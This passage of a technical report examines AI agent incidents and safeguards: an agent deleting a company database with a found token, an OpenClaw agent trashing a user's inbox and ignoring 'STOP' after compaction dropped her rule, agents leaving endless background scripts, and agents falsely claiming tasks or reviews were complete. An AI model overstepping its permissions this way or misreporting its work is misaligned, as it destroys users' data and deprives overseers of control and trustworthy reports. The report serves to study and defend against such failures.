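  "sub":   "developer@pocketos.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "aud":   "railway-api",
  "scope": "staging:read staging:deploy",
  "exp":   1777042800
}
```

The first line names the person and the second names the agent acting for them. The remaining lines give the service that should accept the token, what the token permits and when it expires, which is 15:00 UTC on the day of the deletion. The provider can record both names and apply stricter rules to agents than to people. But the standard does not require the new token to permit less than the old one, and it allows tokens that leave out the agent's name.

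Finally, a credential vault keeps the key away from the agent. The agent names a stored connection and specifies a request. A separate program, which the agent cannot read or change, adds the key and sends the request to the provider.

The table takes the PocketOS request and applies each of these rules alone.

| Rule | What happens to the request | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The token covers only domains | Railway accepts the token but refuses `volumeDelete` | The agent finds a broader token |
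| Tokens expire after an hour | Railway rejects the old token | The developer created the token within the past hour |
| The agent has its own account, limited to staging | Railway refuses if the agent uses that account | The domain token in the file still works |
| The agent gets its token by exchange, limited to staging | Railway refuses and records both the agent and the developer | The domain token in the file still works |
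| A vault holds an account token | The agent finds no token, but can ask the vault to send the request, and Railway deletes the volume | The vault protects the key, not the database |
| A vault also blocks deletions | The vault refuses to send the request | Someone forgets to block another harmful operation |

With all of these rules in place, the agent would find no working token in the files. If it requested a deletion through the vault, the vault would reject the request, and Railway would block it if it got through. Staging and production may have shared the volume, a possibility the agent raised in its reply to Crane. If they did, restricting the agent to staging might not have protected the volume, but a ban on deletions would have.

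The agent would still have to deal with the credential mismatch. It might report the problem and stop until a developer could help, or it might look for another way around it. These rules limit the damage from a bad decision but don't improve the agent's decisions.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect to Railway through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the server uses short-lived tokens that are not stored on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, and it can bypass the server if it has a token of its own, as with the gateway that Kelly proposed after the DN42 scan. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in saying that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the server offers only a fixed set of tools. In September,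 Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) announced a command that connects agents to the MCP server using the developer's existing login, which is convenient but does not give the agent its own identity.

### A test of a credential vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vault can let an agent's code use a key without revealing it. They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 with their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault. In each experiment, the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with access to one stored connection. One experiment used a connection to GitHub, and the other used a connection to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

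The researchers set an expected result for each of 16 checks before they began. Some checks looked for the key inside the sandbox. None of the 20 environment variables appeared to contain a secret, and none of the 12 files where programs commonly keep credentials existed. Other checks tested whether the vault could be made to send the key to the wrong place. The code contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, and none of them returned a key. It also contacted OpenAI's API, which replied that the request had no credential. Finally, the researchers checked that the vault worked. The code asked GitHub which user was logged in and got a valid answer, even though the code contained no key.

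All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the connection to FRED did not work. The vault was set up to put the key in a header, a labelled line sent with the request, while FRED requires it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues reasonably count this as a functional failure rather than a security failure. However, it leaves the GitHub connection as the only proof that the vault could supply a key while keeping it hidden. The researchers did not test several known ways of stealing credentials, such as redirecting a request to another site after the vault has added the key.

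The study's most useful finding for a case like PocketOS comes from the researchers' own estimates rather than an experiment. They scored eight threats from 1 to 25, before and after adding a vault. The score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. An agent that cannot see a key can still use it to delete a database. The researchers had a reason to favour the vault, which makes the small improvement more believable. They recommend narrow permissions, a separate check on each action, and human approval for deletions and changes to production systems.

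A vault also puts many keys in one place. Railway stores its customers' variables, which often include keys, and in October 2026 an attacker broke into its systems. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker obtained and decrypted variables from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A company that moves its keys from developers' laptops to a vault reduces the chance that an agent will find one, but a single break-in can then expose many keys, even if no agent makes a mistake. Short-lived tokens help here too, since a stolen one soon stops working.

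### What the agent's own software enforces

Vaults and narrow tokens work outside the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much protection there is inside it. The paper argues that coding agents now do much of what an operating system does, since they manage files, start programs, use the network and load extensions. An operating system also keeps programs from interfering with one another. The researchers looked in current agents for equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over with their protection intact, 65 were missing, and the rest were weaker, altered or new. The missing mechanisms included separate levels of privilege and an activity log that the agent cannot change. The title refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs with full control of the machine.

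Documentation often does not show whether software enforces a limit or the model is only instructed to follow it. The researchers therefore ran 13 experiments on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Of the 25 mechanisms these covered, the results matched the researchers' analysis for 16, refined it for seven and changed the verdict on two from missing to weak.

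In one experiment, the agent's file tool refused to write a file, but the agent could still write it with a shell command because the check applied only to the file tool. Similarly, if a developer tries to hide tokens by blocking their folder only in the file tool, an agent may still be able to read them through the shell. A restriction that the operating system imposes on everything the agent runs would be harder to avoid.

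Sub-agents, which an agent starts to work on parts of a task, inherited their parent's permissions. If the parent had a production key, a sub-agent that only needed to read a log could have the same access. Stopping a task did not always stop the program it had started. An operator who tried to stop a deletion script might be told that it had stopped while it was still running.

The experiments tested whether limits could be bypassed, not how often agents bypass them in ordinary work, and they did not include Cursor. But they do support Crane's complaint about relying on written rules. Li and colleagues apply a long-standing test for security controls, which requires that a control cannot be bypassed or tampered with and can be verified. They conclude that rules in a prompt meet none of these requirements.

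### Standards for agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to encourage common standards for secure agents. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they are authorised to do. It asked for comments by 2 April, about three weeks before PocketOS lost its database. The initiative and the paper are early steps, and neither is a standard that a provider can implement. Kenney and colleagues, who drew up their recommendations in the autumn, cited more general NIST documents, such as its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. They also cited OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for developers, whose list of the top risks in MCP systems includes mishandled tokens and exposed secrets.

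Providers can improve their tokens without waiting for new standards. OAuth and token exchange already exist, but each service decides which permissions to offer. Railway could have fully adopted OAuth token exchange and still offered no permission limited to domains.

### Making deletions reversible

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would now be recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab says that Railway also delayed the deletion of the volumes' backups. These delays protect customers who have never thought about token permissions, as long as someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the archive could be permanently lost before anyone looks on Monday. In September, Railway added commands for restoring a database to an earlier moment, such as 30 minutes ago. The restored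 copy runs separately and leaves the original untouched, so a mistake during the recovery should not cause further damage.

Chandler describes a similar case that Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, reported in March 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, tried to remove them and deleted the production database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, after Grigorev paid for a higher level of support. He then added backups in more places, daily tests that the backups could be restored, and settings in Terraform and AWS that block deletions. These measures didn't change the agent, and they also protect against a tired employee or a faulty script. It isn't always clear whether the agent, a person or a script is to blame.

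In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim in its headline but also reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Four days later, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. TV4 may prefer that explanation, but it spoke on the record and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, so this should not be counted as an agent incident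 without further evidence. The backup also failed, but the raw footage survived. The editors have to cut the season again, which has moved its premiere from 22 November to 2027.

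## An emptied inbox: how a long run can lose the user's instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her email without asking her. Her instruction covered the deletion, whereas none of the rules that PocketOS's agent quoted clearly covered deleting a storage volume.

### A test inbox and a real one

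Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. The agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent was archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to check her personal inbox too. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which are reproduced in a blog post, Willison (2026).

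The agent started moving mail to the trash. Willison describes a screenshot in which a comment in one of the agent's commands reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for messages on a "keep list". Another comment describes looping until everything old is gone. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes, which ended the deletions.

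It is unclear how much mail the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds of messages, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports thousands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete mail, and the posts that Willison quotes give no number. The account was on Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of them.

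Yue's own explanation was that "my real inbox was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is its context window. An agent that works through an inbox gradually fills this window with email. Context compaction makes room by replacing older parts of the text with a summary. OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a page of its documentation, describes roughly these steps:

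1. The conversation approaches the limit, or the model returns an error because the text is too long.
2. OpenClaw reminds the agent to save important notes to files.
3. A model summarises the older messages, and OpenClaw stores the summary in the transcript.
4. On the next turn, the model reads the summary and the most recent messages. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

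For example, suppose a user writes "Suggest deletions, wait for my approval", and the runtime compacts the context at 100,000 tokens. In a re-creation of Yue's case by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, the average email took up about 340 tokens. At that size, a test inbox of 50 emails needs 17,000 tokens, so compaction never happens and the instruction stays in view. In a large inbox, the agent reaches the threshold after about 290 emails. By then the instruction is the oldest message in the conversation, and the model might write this summary:

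> Task: clean up the inbox. Reviewed 290 messages. Delete newsletters, promotions and expired notices. Keep anything from family, the bank or the school. Next: continue with the remaining messages.

This summary is a useful record of the work, but it changes "suggest deletions" to "clean up the inbox" and omits the need for approval. If the user now writes "keep going", the model will have no instruction in its context to wait. The next compaction will summarise this summary, so the rule will stay missing unless the user repeats it or the agent searches the old transcript.

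Summaries also stay short however long the history is. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, making the history ten times as long increased the summary only from 672 tokens to 857, so there was less room for any single rule among far more material.

Developers know that rules matter. In the compaction prompt for its Codex CLI, reprinted in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI asks the model to include "constraints, or user preferences" in the summary. Keeping everything in context would not help. In *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026), an agent that filled in expense reports completed 71.0% of them with its full history and 91.6% with only its last few tool calls and a summary of the earlier work.

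### How often rules disappear

Wang and colleagues gave their agent an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but not to act until told to. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. After compaction, a scripted user sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion. The researchers ran the agent up to compaction 20 times, then continued each run separately from five different messages, for a total of 100 sessions.

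| Stage | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Before compaction | 100 | 0 |
| After compaction, rule missing from the summary | 75 | 28 |
| After compaction, rule kept in the summary | 25 | 2 |
| After compaction, user repeats the rule | 100 | 13 |

The agent deleted mail in 37% of the sessions where the summary lost the rule and in 8% of those where it kept it. These percentages are rough, because the sessions shared only 20 summaries, and five of those contained the rule. The last row comes from a second set of continuations, in which the user restated the rule straight after compaction. That more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but some agents still broke the rule they had just read. One wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation while sending the deletion, and eventually deleted eight emails.

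The researchers also inserted 15 different rules into long conversations. The compaction methods they tested kept 17% of the rules on average, but GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the type of conversation. Rules stated near the end usually survived more often than rules stated at the start, where users tend to put them.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks in which a later request conflicted with an earlier rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while the full conversation was in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, the models broke it 30% of the time. Chen also gave models each other's summaries. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's, so a model that normally follows a rule can fail because another model left it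 out of the summary. The 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Chen forced the summaries to be very short. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%.

Stronger models lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. Part of that increase may come from the mix of models, since the later summaries came from the runs that compacted most often. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Newer models may do better. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules did not start it.

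Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. They attribute the difference to the model keeping what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing what it must not touch. An agent can also often use the files it has already written to work out what it is building, but those files do not record a ban that appeared only in the chat.

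### What probably happened to Yue's instruction

The evidence supports Yue's explanation but doesn't prove it. The agent had worked on a small inbox and failed on a large one, as we would expect if compaction were the cause. The comments in its commands also fit, because the agent mentioned a keep list, which is a detail of the task, but wrote as if the deletions were already authorised.

However, the agent may have broken a rule that was still in its context, as happened in a few of Wang and colleagues' sessions. It was also archiving mail in other accounts at Yue's request, and may have thought that permission covered this inbox. The compaction summary would help show whether the rule was still in context. OpenClaw saves the summary on disk, but the posts Willison quotes do not include it. Without it, the claim that compaction removed the rule depends on Yue's report, and the AI Incident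 Database attributes the claim to her.

The agent's later apology is weak evidence, like the PocketOS "confession". Tom's Hardware reports that the agent told Yue she had a "right to be upset" and described what had happened. But according to IBTimes UK, Yue had opened that exchange by telling the agent it seemed to be deleting her emails without her approval.

### Why the agent did not stop

Compaction does not explain why the agent continued after Yue told it to stop, because those messages were new. OpenClaw's software aborts the run when it receives certain phrases. It passes other messages to the model as ordinary text, which the model may not obey.

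Commenters told Yue that a plain "stop" was one of those phrases, Tom's Hardware reports. Her own wordings probably were not. In release notes published within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and began accepting punctuation after a phrase, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The notes do not mention Yue. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now lists all three of her wordings, but the phrase must still be the whole message. "Stop deleting my email" is not on the list and would presumably go to the model. A looser match would sometimes abort a run by mistake, for instance when someone asked the agent to add "stop at the pharmacy" to a shopping list.

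By default, OpenClaw now holds a new message to the model until the next time the run calls the model. If the agent is running a command that deletes hundreds of emails, that may not happen until the command finishes. Users can choose to have every new message abort the run immediately. That would have suited Yue that evening, but an afterthought such as "keep the receipts too" would also interrupt the work. The public accounts do not show which setting Yue used or whether the model ever read her messages.

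Aborting the conversation may also leave background programs running, as the experiment with always-on agents shows in more detail. OpenClaw's FAQ gives a separate command for killing these programs, but tells the user to ask the agent to run it, which is little use if the agent is ignoring messages. Yue's solution worked because killing the processes on the Mac mini did not depend on the model. Someone away from home could instead use a phone to revoke the agent's access in their Google account settings.

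Neither method reverses a deletion Gmail has already carried out. Recovering the messages depends on the mail service keeping a copy, and on the agent having moved them to the trash instead of deleting them permanently. Even if they are all in the trash, the user has to separate the agent's deletions from their own.

### Instructions in the text and limits outside it

After the incident, Yue's agent added her rule to a memory file. The rule is safer there than in a chat message if the runtime reloads the file after each compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message, which holds standing instructions that the runtime keeps out of the summary. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, and by 45 when it was in a memory entry that the runtime compacted with everything else.

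Wang and colleagues automated this protection. A small model reads each message from the user and copies any lasting rule to a separate list, which the runtime attaches to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. Chen's similar method, called pinning, added only about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. Agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions they were asked to take.

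A rule that survives can also stay in force too long. "Don't act until I tell you to" should lapse once the user approves, but Wang and colleagues describe a list with no step for removing old rules. Summaries can also contain the opposite error, a permission that no longer exists. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found unsupported approvals in 0.1% of the summaries by one small model and 1.3% of those by another. In one case, a person had approved a change and then withdrawn the approval, but a sentence in the summary still mentioned the approval. The agent made the change in two of four reruns with that sentence, and in none when Chu replaced it with neutral text.

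Limits outside the model do not depend on the summary. Read-only access, the kind of narrow credential PocketOS lacked, would have let Yue's agent suggest deletions, which was all she had asked for, but not carry them out. Before the incident, OpenClaw also had a command for approving or denying individual actions. But Yue's agent appears to have used the same program to search and to delete mail. A user who permanently approved that program to avoid a prompt for every search might also have approved the deletions.

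Such limits apply equally to an old newsletter and a boarding pass. A cap of 50 deletions an hour would have let the agent delete 50 important emails, and the agent can learn which ones matter to the user only from instructions. Limits and instructions can work together if the agent has read-only access and lists the emails it suggests deleting. The user ticks the ones to delete, and a simple program with no language model deletes only those.

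## An experiment with always-on agents: loops and false reports of success

Yue's agent would presumably have stopped once it ran out of old email. Other tasks have no natural end, and in most agent programs the model decides when a task is finished. The model can keep going when nothing is left to do, or report success too early. Both happened in *Agents of Chaos*, the study in which Shapira and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents around the clock in February 2026.

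### Six agents and twenty researchers

Each of the six agents had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account, memory files and access to Discord, a chat service. All six could run any shell command, and some had administrator rights. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. Most of the researchers were not the agents' owners, the people who had set up the agents and controlled their machines.

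Shapira and colleagues looked for single convincing examples of failure and did not measure failure rates, so their study can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channel. People prompted most of what the agents did. The looping tests used only Ash and Flux, so they provide no evidence about Claude.

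### Four attempts to make the agents loop

The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop, using instructions from someone who did not own the agents.

They began with a request that had a clear end, asking Ash to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, then recognised that it had reached the end and declared the file system stable.

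The next request was for a task with no end. Ash was to write the time of its latest check into a file and also watch that file to see whether it was out of date, so each check would change the file it was checking. Ash didn't get stuck, but it wrote two shell scripts with no end condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later. But it left its two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

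For the third attempt, the researcher had Ash contact Flux on Discord to compare notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but did not intervene. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

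Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so every reply called for another. The agents began designing a protocol for coordinating their work, though nobody had asked them to. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

Published accounts differ on how long this exchange lasted. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports at least nine days and roughly 60,000 tokens, the figures in the first version of the paper. According to the researchers' web edition, which links to the chat logs, the agents talked for about an hour on 8 February and then stopped their own relay jobs. The web edition is probably right, because it gives a date and readers can compare it with the logs.

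Even the larger figure is very low for a loop. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step reads 60,000 tokens in its first five steps. It is more worrying that a stranger's casual requests left programs running on the owner's machine with nothing to end them.

### Jobs that outlast the conversation

Once Ash had started the two scripts, they ran without the model, using no tokens and adding nothing to the conversation. An owner who read only the agent's messages would have thought the task was finished. Stopping the agent might not have stopped the scripts, as Li and colleagues found with programs that coding agents had started. To find programs left running this way, the owner has to list the machine's running processes and scheduled jobs.

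An operator can avoid this by running each task in a disposable environment and deleting it afterwards, along with any scripts still running there. That suits a coding task better than an always-on agent, because the agent keeps its memory on the same machine and the operator wants some of its background jobs to keep running.

Ordinary instructions can also lack a stopping point. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked the agent to invent its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. Refining the instruction took several days. Even under the final rule, the agent may never answer an email that the owner opens first, because that email is no longer unread.

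Storage can grow without limit in the same way. A researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each agent created a file about her that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the email server stopped working. The owner was watching the storage as part of the test, but the agents had not warned him about the load they were creating. Ten attachments total about 100 MB, or 0.5% of an agent's 20 GB of storage, so the limit was probably in the mail system rather than on the agent's disk.

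### What a loop costs

A loop that does involve the model gets more expensive as it goes on, because the model rereads the whole context at every step. Suppose the context starts at *c* tokens and grows by *g* tokens per step. The model reads *c* tokens at the first step, *c* + *g* at the next, and *c* + *g*(*N* − 1) at step *N*. Over *N* steps it reads a total of

*Nc* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2

With *c* = 10,000 and *g* = 1,000, the agent reads 5.95 million tokens in a 100-step loop and 21.9 million in a 200-step loop, or 3.7 times as many.

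Caching and compaction both reduce the bill. With caching, the model provider stores its processing of text that has not changed since the last request and charges less for reading it again. The discount varies, so the table uses an assumed price for cached text of a tenth of the normal price. The compaction figures are for an agent whose context is cut to 10,000 tokens, including the summary, whenever it reaches 50,000. They also include the text read to write each summary.

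| Steps | Full history | Full history with caching (full-price equivalent) | Compaction without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.95 million | 0.69 million | 2.85 million |
| 200 | 21.9 million | 2.38 million | 6.1 million |
| 400 | 83.8 million | 8.75 million | 12.3 million |

Caching makes each step much cheaper, but the total cost still more than triples when the number of steps doubles. Providers also keep cached text for only a limited time, so an agent that wakes every half hour may pay full price each time. With compaction, the total cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

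But compaction can also cause the loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted how often an agent repeated an earlier tool call and got exactly the same result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the runtime compacted the history at 4,096 tokens. Compaction barely reduced token use, from 24,300 to 23,900 per task, because the agent took more steps.

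To find the cause, the researchers copied 300 compacted histories and removed the record of the most recent call from each copy. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Missing records explain only part of the looping, because in a quarter of the compacted runs the agent repeated a call that was still recorded verbatim in its context. The limit of 4,096 tokens is far lower than most operators would choose, but the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro also looped 2.9 times as often with compaction.

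### Limits and how they fail

Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but the limit may be missing or in the wrong place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a scanner that searches source code for loops with no effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. The scan missed at least seven others. When the model returns an empty answer, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of retries. These flaws could cause an endless run, but the scan does not show how often they have.

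**Step limits.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of stopping an agent after 50 steps. This is simple and ends any loop inside a single run, but it also cuts off long tasks that are going well. Two agents that keep messaging each other can avoid the limit if each message starts a new run with a new count. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) analyses a similar problem in workflows where a failed stage can send work back to an earlier one. If each stage has its own allowance of restarts, two stages can restart each other forever. The paper proves that the work must end if the whole workflow shares one allowance, and the operator can then calculate the maximum number of attempts beforehand. A shared limit on messages would have ended the exchange between Ash and Flux.

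**Time limits** stop an agent whether it is busy or waiting. A one-hour limit on Ash's run would not have affected its scripts, because they were separate programs. Each script and scheduled job therefore needs its own expiry date, and the operator has to allow extra time for slow but legitimate work such as a large download.

**Budgets.** A cap on tokens per run limits the cost directly, but an agent that wakes on a schedule can get a fresh budget each time, so the operator also needs a daily cap. A token budget would not have stopped Ash's scripts or reduced the DN42 bill. If the runtime checks the budget only between attempts, one long attempt can overshoot it. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore enforce the budget during an attempt and hold back a reserve so that the agent can leave a written handover. In their own project, they found six cases of a limit that was declared but never enforced.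 Operators should therefore test their limits. Setting one very low and seeing whether the run stops would reveal many such faults.

An agent that retries a failed request every second makes 86,400 attempts a day. If it doubles the wait after each failure, from one second up to an hour, it makes about 35 on the first day. This protects the external service and gives a person time to notice, but if the request keeps failing, the loop never ends unless there is a maximum number of attempts. Delays also don't prevent duplicate actions. If a mail server sent a message but its confirmation got lost, the agent's next attempt sends the message again.

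**Repetition detection.** *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly tried to read a file that didn't exist. Its developers made the runtime compute a short fingerprint of each tool call from the tool's name and settings, and compare it with the last 20 fingerprints. This catches an identical loop within three repetitions, long before a step limit would.

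It is difficult to decide what counts as a repetition. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted runs in which an agent made the same call at least three times in a row, and found them in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. Its example is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be progress if each command moved the agent somewhere new. Comparing the results too, as Chen and colleagues did, avoids this mistake but causes others. If a result includes the current time, it is different every time, so the detector misses the loop. If an agent is sensibly waiting for a long job, it repeatedly gets "still running", and the detector wrongly reports a loop.

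Agents can also get stuck without repeating a call. The model that repeated calls in 28.9% of samples had nearly identical consecutive reasoning in 55.3%, so a detector that checked only for repeated calls would have missed many of these cases. It would also have missed the exchange between Ash and Flux, who kept writing new messages.

Blocking a repeated call may not get the agent unstuck. Chen and colleagues tried a filter that refused repeats and returned the earlier result, but Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the filter. They had more success training the model, with its repeated calls as bad examples and the next different call in the same run as a good one. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, and the average number of steps fell from 15 to fewer than five. The model still completed only about a quarter of the tasks,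 so training mainly helped it fail sooner and at lower cost. For larger models, training also raised the success rate. Operators who rent a closed model usually can't retrain it this way.

The monitor in *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) combines several weak signs of trouble, such as unusual changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. It raised an alarm in 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and in 6.6% of successful ones. At the same permitted rate of false alarms, it caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for a simple token count. A token budget that alerts someone is therefore a reasonable start for an operator with no monitor, though both methods miss most failures.

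### Runs that end with a false report

None of these limits helps when an agent stops early and says it has finished. Kumar and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3.7-plus 361 tasks in a web browser, a spreadsheet and other desktop programs. It failed 71, of which six reached the limit of 100 steps and 64 ended with the agent claiming success. The agent could have declared failure, but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. In one run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" in its reasoning and then marked the task as done.

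The agent's claims of success were correct 80.7% of the time. It completed 80.3% of all the tasks, so a claim of success gave the operator almost no extra evidence that a task was complete.

Ash made a more consequential false report after a researcher emailed it a fictional password as a secret and then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives and asking for confirmation twice, it reset its own mail program, lost access to the account and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner then logged in to Proton, the mail provider, and found the email still there. On another occasion, Ash told a researcher that it had removed the researcher's details from its memory and that "the record is gone". It had removed the names from its files, but the whole conversation was still in its context, and a second researcher noticed the contradiction.

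Newer models also misreport their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and state what their review had covered. The files fitted in each model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

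By this generous measure, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete. In 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have covered everything or did not mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 59%. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

### Checking the result

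An agent's summary cannot replace a check because the model writes it only from the context it already has. Ash's context contained the result of a local reset and nothing about the copy on Proton's servers, so even a careful summary could not have established that the email was gone.

The transcript is a better source for some claims. Smyth and colleagues checked whether an agent had opened a file by comparing its report with its recorded tool calls, and an operator could automate the same comparison. A transcript is much less useful for checking claims about an external service, because it contains only what the service returned at the time.

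A popular shortcut for checking an agent's report is to have another model read the transcript. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service, where a database recorded whether the agent had changed a booking or issued a refund. Five models acted as judges, with several prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. A simple statistical classifier of the words in the transcript scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data, though it needs labelled examples from the same kind of work. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are old, and current models may do better.

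The same study suggests that agents make fewer false reports of success when a second party has access to the system. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in almost half of their failures. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system too, they did so in only 3%. Advani cautions that this does not prove that checking made the difference, because the telecom tasks differed in other ways.

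To check whether Ash's email was deleted, a separate program should log in to the Proton account and search for the message. Ash's own mail program had no access to the account after the reset, so a search there would have found nothing and seemed to confirm the deletion. The separate program could fail in the same way, so it should also search for an email known to be in the account, to show that the search works.

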